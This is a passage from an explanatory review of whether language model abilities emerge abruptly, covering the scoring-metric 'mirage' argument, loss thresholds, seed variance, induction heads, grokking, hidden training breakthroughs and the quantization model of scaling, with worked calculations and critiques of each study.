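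The older and larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, solved 1 of 15 alone and 3 of 15 in the three roles. With so few puzzles, the gap between the two models working alone could easily be due to chance. But if the models were equally good, a gap as large as the one in the three roles, 12 against 3, would occur only about 3 times in 1,000. The smaller model did better, so its advantage can't have come from having more parameters.

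A proper test would compare models from a single family, trained in the same way at many closely spaced sizes and given the same prompts. It would also need several random seeds at each size, to separate the effect of scale from luck. Researchers would still have to decide how to measure scale, for example by parameters or by training computation. Wei and colleagues report above-chance results on MMLU subjects for Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters and for Gopher at 280 billion, a fourfold difference. But the two models took about the same amount of computation to train, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on much more text.

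## Are the sudden jumps produced by the way abilities are scored?

A curve of ability against model size depends on the scoring rule as well as on the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produces many of the reported jumps. They say larger models get steadily better at choosing each token, but researchers score the outputs in a way that makes this improvement look sudden.

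Other researchers had already suspected that scoring methods produced the sudden jumps. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench team saw abrupt improvements disappear when they used scores that gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues also found that loss on a task usually fell smoothly even where accuracy seemed to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from this idea and tested them.

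### The arithmetic of an exact answer

An exact-match score counts an answer only if every part of it is right. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. Then

P(whole answer right) = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token (−ln *p*) | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
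|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising *p* by 0.2 means the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, but its exact-match score goes up by 3 points if the rise is from 0.3 to 0.5 and by 42 points if it is from 0.7 to 0.9.

To bring in size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. With constants *b* and *c*, the loss is (N/c)^(−b), and so

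P(whole answer right) = exp(−L·(N/c)^(−b))

With b = 0.5 in this formula, a model scores the same on five-token answers as a model 25 times smaller does on one-token answers. On the usual logarithmic axis for size, the two curves have the same shape, but the five-token curve starts to rise at sizes 25 times larger. So under this law, exact matching delays the rise without making it steeper. If a family has only a few models, all but the largest may therefore score close to zero.

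Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors aren't really independent. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. At the extreme, if a model got either every token right or every token wrong, its exact-match score would be *p*, whatever the answer's length. They therefore had to check that real scores fall with length roughly as p^L does.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single letter. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general case as

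A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous hidden score, τ is the threshold for success and A is the share of successes that people see.

Suppose the average hidden score rises steadily from one point below the threshold to one point above it. If scores on individual questions vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the share of successes rises from 16% to 84%. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 points, the share rises from almost 0% to almost 100%, and nearly all of the change happens in the middle half of the range. A test whose questions are all about equally hard will therefore show the sharpest jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises anyone claiming emergence to account for difficulty, use a continuous score where possible, and try other prompts, including some without worked examples.

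### Zero right answers out of a hundred

A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 will get about 1 in 400 five-token answers entirely right. If researchers ask it 100 questions, they have a 78% chance of seeing no right answers. They would need to ask about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a limit of resolution, separate from the choice of score. A test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate between 0 and 1%. An ability counts as emergent only if smaller models lack it, and a score of zero on a short test is poor evidence that they lack it.

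### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its interface in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and each prompt included two worked examples.

When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores stayed low for the smaller models and then rose sharply. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

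This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do the task. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. With only four data points, we can't tell how performance changed between those two sizes, whichever score we use.

### The survey of BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't question most of the other models in the dispute, because companies kept them private. They looked instead at published results on BIG-Bench. For each combination of a task, a score and a model family, they calculated

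emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the change from one model to the next larger one. (The emergence score is negative if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest.) It is large when the overall change is much bigger than a typical step.

Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods. In a list Jason Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the claimed abilities were scored by exact match or the multiple-choice rule. LaMDA's results were available in enough detail to rescore, so researchers chose tasks on which it seemed to improve suddenly under the multiple-choice rule. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

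The 92% figure would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two scores. If nearly all results use them, most jumps will appear under these scores whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff. They say Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case only if its emergence score was over 100, whereas they think a score of 20 or more might reasonably qualify. But Berti and colleagues' own example of a jump, four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of only 8.5. The score is low because the smaller models were already improving, so the formula doesn't reliably detect jumps at either cutoff.

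Schaeffer and colleagues also note how many combinations of task, score and model family there are to search for jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they estimate about 40 scores per task and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they say about a million), so a few would probably show a jump by chance.

### Making jumps on purpose

If scoring can create jumps, researchers should be able to make them where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with networks that process images:

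- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.
- They trained Transformers to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose with size. When a success meant getting several characters in a row right, the curve looked like a published emergent ability.
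- They got a similar result for handwritten digits with a convolutional network, an older design for images, by requiring it to classify up to ten digits without a mistake.

These experiments establish that a scoring rule alone can produce a sudden jump, but they can't show that one caused the jumps in any particular language model.

### Smooth under which score?

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. Stanford HAI, a research institute at his university, quotes him as saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's weaker claim, that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages. The paper also warns readers not to conclude that language models can't have emergent abilities.

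Edit distance is a questionable measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2,724 to 4,237 + 5,487 is one edit away from the correct answer, 9,724, but wrong by 7,000. Partial credit can also reward a method that doesn't work. Adding each column of this sum without carrying gives 9,614, which has two of the four digits right. If a larger model then learned to carry, its exact-match score on such sums would jump, while its edit distance on this one would fall from two to zero. The steady curve for GPT-3 doesn't rule out a change like this somewhere in the 26-fold gap.

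Berti and colleagues also complain that the plots with extra test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that the rise is still very large. Adding questions shows that the smaller models' scores weren't zero, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the models.

Scores that give partial credit can also create sudden jumps, which critics of the scoring explanation sometimes overlook. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues had already explained in an appendix why BLEU can change abruptly. It multiplies together the results for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of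 four. A jump under BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their argument. Berti and colleagues also mention jumps under partial credit in tasks about chemical elements and phonetic spelling, which would need similar checks.

### When only a perfect answer will do

Exact answers often matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring method depends on what people want. If a model goes from rarely giving a usable answer to usually giving one, its users benefit suddenly, even if the probability of each token changed gradually.

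The effect grows with the length of the task. A model that has to complete 100 steps without a mistake will succeed 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable on each step, and 90% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable. A customer would see this small improvement in each step as a tool starting to work.

A smooth curve drawn afterwards also doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues call the rescored improvement "predictable", but they already had the largest model's answers. A forecast would have to estimate *p* for a model that nobody had trained yet, and small errors in *p* become large errors in the exact-match score. If the forecast is 0.9 and the true value could be between 0.85 and 0.95, the score on five-token answers could be anywhere from 44% to 77%.

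### A threshold that remains under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University found that some abilities still appeared suddenly when they changed the scoring method. They plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

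Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, results improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, results stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models did clearly better than guessing on them.

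With the amount of data held fixed, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If loss follows L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^b and the ability starts to improve at a loss of η, the model needs at least

N = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/b)

parameters. Better training can lower the loss without adding parameters, which would explain why an ability can turn up in a model much smaller than the first one to show it.

To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The average probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the task. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower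 is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it spreads its probability evenly, since neither has learned anything about the questions. The models in the experiment didn't get below 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. They believe that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If this guess is right, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth improvement among smaller models was mostly a decrease in overconfidence. Even if it is wrong, a continuous score can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. For example, the probability a model gives to the text of the right option can rise steadily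 while the probabilities of the wrong options rise at the same rate.

Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two exams, so exact matching might still explain the flat stretch on the word problems. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with another developer's loss. They also found that performance stays flat until the loss falls to the threshold, then climbs gradually rather than jumping, like the giant cluster in a random network. This pattern still contradicts the claim that continuous scores always reveal steady progress from the start.

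### One run per size

Both sides of the argument usually look at one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many runs that differed only in their random seed. They found that near the size where an ability seems to appear, the runs often split into those that have learned it and those that haven't, with few in between.

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%. The four results have a 54% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success, an 8% chance of all being the same, and a 39% chance of including a larger model that does worse than a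 smaller one.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on small models, since nobody could afford hundreds of full-size training runs:

| Task | Models | Runs per setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | New Transformers with 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 attention heads per layer | 200 | No successes at the smallest sizes; two groups from 3 layers or 2 heads upwards |
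| Count in sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | New Transformers with 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | Two groups at many sizes; the failing group disappeared at the largest |
| Answer MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), partly reset and retrained | 80, or 20 for some of the larger models | Two groups for the smaller model when 10% of the new training data was MMLU questions |
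| Turn English statements into questions | New Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One group around 70% correct at 3 layers; at 6 layers most runs scored 100% and some scored 0% |

In the addition experiment, the models wrote the answer backwards and received labels showing which digits belonged together. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. Over the same sizes, the share of runs with more than 20% of sums right rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The only sudden change in these two measures came between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum size at which the task can be learned. It is well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size could easily misplace the threshold.

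In the counting experiment, the results for one seed formed an abrupt curve and those for another formed a nearly straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 seeds. Sharing a seed doesn't meaningfully connect models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws. As the models got wider, their average score also fell before it rose. The successful runs kept improving, but over part of the range there were fewer of them.

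The two groups can be runs that learned different rules, as in the question task, where models learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could do this by moving the main verb's auxiliary or, more simply, the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" At six layers, most runs consistently applied one rule or the other, so an average score of 50% across them would describe almost none of them.

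### Do the two groups come from the scoring?

Exact matching could by itself create two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. They used the highest loss because mistakes were rare and an average over all the tokens would have hidden them. The runs still fell into two groups, although this measure, while demanding, has no cutoff that could separate similar models.

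On MMLU, the losses of the 80 smaller models also formed separate groups. A statistical test put the chance of seeing such a clear split at less than 1 in 1,000 if there were only one group. The same models' losses on ordinary training text formed a single smooth group, so the split was specific to MMLU and not caused by some runs going badly in general.

The MMLU experiment differs more from the original observations than it first appears. The researchers took trained models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the part that produces the output, and trained them again on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the smaller models scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce a valid choice. With 10%, some still scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored about 25% or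 better. Most of this jump therefore comes from learning to answer in the right format. The larger model did well with 10% exam questions in every run, but its size may not be the only reason, because it went through its training data five times and the smaller one went through it twice.

Later work makes it less likely that the effect is limited to toy tasks and reset models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the emergence of abilities also depends on the seed in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It also finds sharp rises in a continuous score, the probability of the right token. Nobody has trained a model the size of GPT-3 hundreds of times, so it is unknown how much of the original evidence came from lucky or unlucky runs.

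### Which jumps does scoring explain?

The scoring explanation is most convincing when answers are long and must be perfect to count, the test is short, and the models are few and far apart in size. GPT-3's four-digit sums meet nearly all of these conditions. Berti and colleagues also describe evidence for gradual improvement from a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of openly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the study's 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. But the collections mix models with different designs and training data. If each family improved abruptly at a different size, the combined curve would still be smooth.

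Scoring doesn't explain the flat stretches that Du and colleagues found in the probability of the right option, or the groups that Zhao and colleagues found in the loss. It also doesn't explain a result from Gu and colleagues (2025) that Berti and colleagues report. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text, and models began to learn the facts in the biographies only when the model was above a certain size or the biographies made up more than a certain share of the training data. The change was just as sharp in the loss.

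Even in three-digit addition, scoring accounts for only part of the rise from 8% to 80% between the two largest GPT-3 models. If errors are independent and the answer has L tokens, the loss per token is −ln(score)/L, and L cancels when we compare the two models. That loss must have fallen to about an eleventh of its value while the model grew 13-fold. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a 13-fold increase in computation would remove only about 12% of the loss above the floor. Exact matching can explain why the smaller models' progress was hard to see, but not why their errors in arithmetic fell so much faster than their errors in text as a whole.

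## Do models change abruptly during training?

Models of different sizes come from separate training runs, each with its own random start. To study change during training, researchers save copies of one network as it learns, called checkpoints, and test each one. Neighbouring checkpoints share a design and nearly all their history, so a better design or a luckier random start can't explain a difference between them. Saving another checkpoint takes little extra work, whereas adding another model size requires a whole training run, so researchers can measure a change closely instead of guessing what happened within a thirteenfold gap between model sizes. They can also retrain the model with one thing altered and see whether the ability still appears.

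Abrupt change during training and abrupt change with model size don't have to occur together. If models of every size learn a skill suddenly but early in training, all the finished models have it, and a plot of skill against size shows no jump.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 Transformers through training to study induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had earlier found in two-layer models. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". In an ordinary Transformer this takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position. The second uses that information to attend to the earlier "Dursley", which followed "Mrs", and raises the probability that "Dursley"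 comes next.

To measure how much a model gained from context, the researchers compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was only 1–2% of training. The overall loss curve had a small bump in this window, the only place where it got steeper instead of flatter.

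This measure is calculated directly from the loss and has no cutoff, so the scoring rule didn't create the abrupt change. The final difference was about the same in models of many sizes, provided they had more than one layer. The change is therefore abrupt during training but almost absent when models of different sizes are compared.

The change improved some predictions and made others worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which the text repeats. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

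Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps the models learned at that point to combine their layers, and this produced both the induction heads and other ways of using context. Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the design. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key" at each earlier position. They replaced the key k at position j with a mixture

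s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j−1)

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. Each key can now carry information about the previous token, so the first of the two heads is no longer necessary. One-layer models then learned to use context as they never had before, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the gain from context.

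The case is weaker for large models. The researchers removed no heads from their full-scale models and had only 15 checkpoints for some of them. They proposed that induction heads also do most of the in-context learning in large models, but this now looks too simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites later work which found that some induction heads turn into heads of another type, which come to dominate learning from worked examples.

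Smaller experiments have examined more closely how induction heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a Transformer had to choose the correct one of two labels in its prompt. It first learned to guess between the two. Then its loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. Barez and colleagues point out that many of the heads in this kind of experiment develop gradually, and that the sharp change comes from adding up their contributions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small model with 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When only those three could change during training, the head still formed, slightly sooner than when all 19 could change.

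### Syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, with three random seeds and found two breakthroughs in a row. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

The first breakthrough was internal, as some attention heads came to specialise in grammatical links between words. In "Birds build ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "build". The researchers inferred each sentence's structure from the strongest attention links and measured the share of words attached correctly. This share rose sharply at the start of the steep drop in loss, then levelled off. The second breakthrough was in behaviour, and began soon after the internal structure had formed, when accuracy started to climb on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one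 sentence is grammatical.

They dated each breakthrough with a formula that, for a measure f and an interval Δ, picks the time t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula picks out the point where the curve speeds up most. Every curve has such a point, however gentle it is, so the formula can date a sudden change but can't show that one happened. The steep fall in the loss itself is better evidence that the change was sudden. The breakthroughs also remained when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the network's weights instead of the number of training steps.

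To test whether the internal structure was necessary, they added a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between linked words)

When λ was positive, penalising the structure, it didn't form and the breakthrough on BLiMP didn't clearly occur. This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of events. But the penalty also makes it harder for the model to attend to the words it needs, such as the subject of a verb. So the experiment shows that BERT needs to attend to those words, but not that it needs specialised heads to do so. Among ordinary runs with different seeds, those with more of the structure did not reliably perform better.

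A negative λ, which rewards the structure, made the model better early in training but worse later. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps made the model worse early but better than an ordinary one at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with some other useful strategy. They didn't identify that strategy, but the loss of the suppressed models also had a break, at around step 6,000.

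### Modular addition

Both of those changes are abrupt even on close inspection. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a change that looks abrupt from outside but is gradual inside the network. They trained small Transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained each network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon gets the training sums right but fails on the others. After much more training, it starts to get those right too, a delayed success called grokking.

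Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number a into a rotation by the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and stores the rotation as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two rotations with a standard identity from trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.

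With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers, which score 0.998 when k = 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of k. With k = 1 and k = 10, for example, the right answer would score 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.85, widening the gap from 0.0015 to 0.15. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the trained Transformers used three to eight values. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting these components from the network.

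Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two main measures. They kept only the part of the output that depends on the chosen values of k to measure how well the rotation method would do without interference. They also removed only that part and tested the network on its training sums to measure how much it relied on memorised answers.

Training fell into three phases. In the first, the network memorised the training sums. In the second, the rotation method steadily improved and the network relied less and less on memory, but its score on new sums stayed poor. In the third, training removed the remaining memorised answers, and the score on new sums jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay as interference from the memorised answers, which act as noise that masks the general method until it is strong enough to overcome them.

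Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking isn't really a sudden shift, which is true of the mechanism inside the model. But the loss on new sums also changes sharply, so the jump doesn't come only from counting right answers, and someone who saw only the model's outputs would have had little warning.

The gradual measures also have a serious limitation, because the researchers could define them only after working out the finished algorithm. A different task may need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a good measure for modular addition is how few frequencies dominate the weights, while a good one for modular multiplication is whether the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines. Even for addition, changing the training settings can lead a network to a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues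 add that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat most of it far fewer times.

Still, in more ordinary training, a model can make progress internally before its output improves, as the syntax experiment showed. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which the attention patterns for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. That knowledge then improved rapidly.

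### Changes that the average hides

Induction heads and syntax were easy to find because they affected enough predictions to change the overall loss. A model could abruptly learn a skill that matters for one token in a thousand without a visible change in the loss curve.

Comparing runs with different seeds can reveal changes that an average hides. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much predictions differed between runs of the Pythia models, using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as they began to use context. After that they slowly became more alike again, except for the smallest models, which ended about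 as different as they had started. The loss fell throughout and did not reflect these reversals.

The models' use of context rises around the last turning point. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so it reaches about 4 billion tokens at step 2,000, which is inside the window that Olsson and colleagues found in other models. The match is rough because the checkpoints at this stage were at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the learning rate was still rising during part of this period, which may have affected the pattern.

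Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for breakthroughs without specifying a skill in advance. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each token separately and attributes changes in that loss to different directions of change in the network's parameters.

Picture the network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Training moves the point. POLCA first picks a few dozen directions in which the loss curves most sharply, choosing them at intervals during training and keeping each at right angles to the others. For a token x and a direction b, it then calculates

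change in x's loss along b ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the slope is −3 and the network moves 0.1 along b. This movement lowers the token's loss by about 0.3. If movement in another direction raises it by 0.3 at the same time, the token's actual loss doesn't change, but POLCA records both effects. It adds up the changes over training and groups tokens whose curves along a direction look alike.

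The main test used a Transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits fairly well, but it didn't separate digits that needed a carried 1 from those that didn't. In the best group from ordinary loss, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, close to the about 47% expected for the tens and hundreds digits of random sums. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% did.

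POLCA had more chances to find a good group, because it searched along as many as 50 directions. Random directions also did well, with a best group of 90.2%. So splitting the loss by direction clearly helps find carrying, but choosing the directions carefully adds little.

The choice matters more for the claim about hidden breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues applied the formula that Chen and colleagues had used to date a break. They counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its average date came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out. 35.5% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for the ordinary loss. But the formula gives a date for any curve, so a slow, late improvement would also count. The comparison with random directions suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't show that all the late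 changes were sudden.

The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. They found groups of tokens with a common grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some of these groups changed quickly along one direction while their actual loss stayed smooth. The researchers chose the final labels by hand after an automatic first step, and tried random directions only in the arithmetic experiment. A sudden change along one direction may also make no difference to users if movement in other directions cancels it. The POLCA results are good evidence that a smooth average can conceal structure in small models, but they don't yet establish that training is mostly a series of breakthroughs.

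### Are these phase transitions?

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and about 600 steps. At each checkpoint they generated text and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. They report a reorganisation around steps 230 to 250 that the loss curve doesn't show. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The number of different wrong words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply, and "you" replaced the fragments "y" and "yo".

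Their main evidence is statistical. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and calculated the index of dispersion,

D = variance of the count / mean of the count

For events that occur independently at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution and D is 1. During training, D for correct words fell from about 1 to well below 1, while D for wrong words rose from below 1 to about 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a change from random to regular use of words.

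A much simpler explanation is that the model was getting more words right. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). Then D is 1 − p for correct words and *p* for wrong ones. As *p* rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for wrong ones. This produces the reported flip without any reorganisation. The Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline because a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones.

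Hong and Hong argue that several independent measures change together. But each word counts as either correct or wrong, so the two counts always add up to 21 and have the same variance. Their other statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also grows as *p* rises. They call these measures continuous and therefore safe from scoring effects, but they describe generating the text by always picking the most likely character, which is itself a cutoff. Even if the probability of "u" after "yo" rises gradually, the output switches from "yo" to "you" as soon as "u" becomes more likely than a space.

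The peak in wrong words and a brief return of D towards 1 for correct words are more interesting, because a steady rise in *p* doesn't by itself produce them. They may mean that the model briefly got worse before it improved. The peak could also occur because longer words allow many more misspellings. The timing is uncertain too, because Hong and Hong describe the text at step 300 as still "approaching transition", some 50 steps after the transition is supposed to have ended.

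A phase transition should get sharper as the system grows, as the giant cluster's appearance does in a random network, so a quick change at about the same step in five runs is not enough to establish one. Researchers could test for this sharpening by training models of many sizes and checking whether the window of change narrows. Hong and Hong used one model and one text, and they leave this test for future work. Olsson and colleagues compare their event to melting ice, and Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" interchangeably with "breakthrough", but neither study includes such a test. "Breakthrough" is the better word for both, because their evidence establishes a fast change but not a critical point.

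## Why would an ability appear abruptly when the average improves smoothly?

Three kinds of theory try to explain how a model can have abrupt breakthroughs while its average loss falls smoothly. In the quantization model, knowledge comes in separate units. Composition theories start from tasks that need several skills at once. The percolation model starts from links between words that join into a large cluster.

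### Knowledge in separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They make three assumptions:

- A model has either learned a unit or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which units it has learned.
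- It learns the most often used units first, because they reduce the loss most.
- The k-th most common unit is used in proportion to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

Take α = 1, so that use is proportional to 1/k². The first unit then accounts for 61% of all uses and the second for 15%. Learning the first 10 units leaves about 5.8% of uses uncovered, learning 100 leaves about 0.6%, and learning 1,000 leaves about 0.06%. If every uncovered use adds the same amount of loss, the loss after n units follows a smooth power law:

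L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

The 101st unit accounts for only 0.006% of uses. Someone who tests for it will see the model go from failure to success, but the average loss hardly changes.

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls as the number of parameters to the power −α. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α + 1), because rarer units need more text. Suppose a unit must appear 100 times in the training data for a model to learn it. With α = 1, the 10th unit then requires about 16,000 training examples and the 100th about 1.6 million, so learning ten times as many units takes 100 times as much data.

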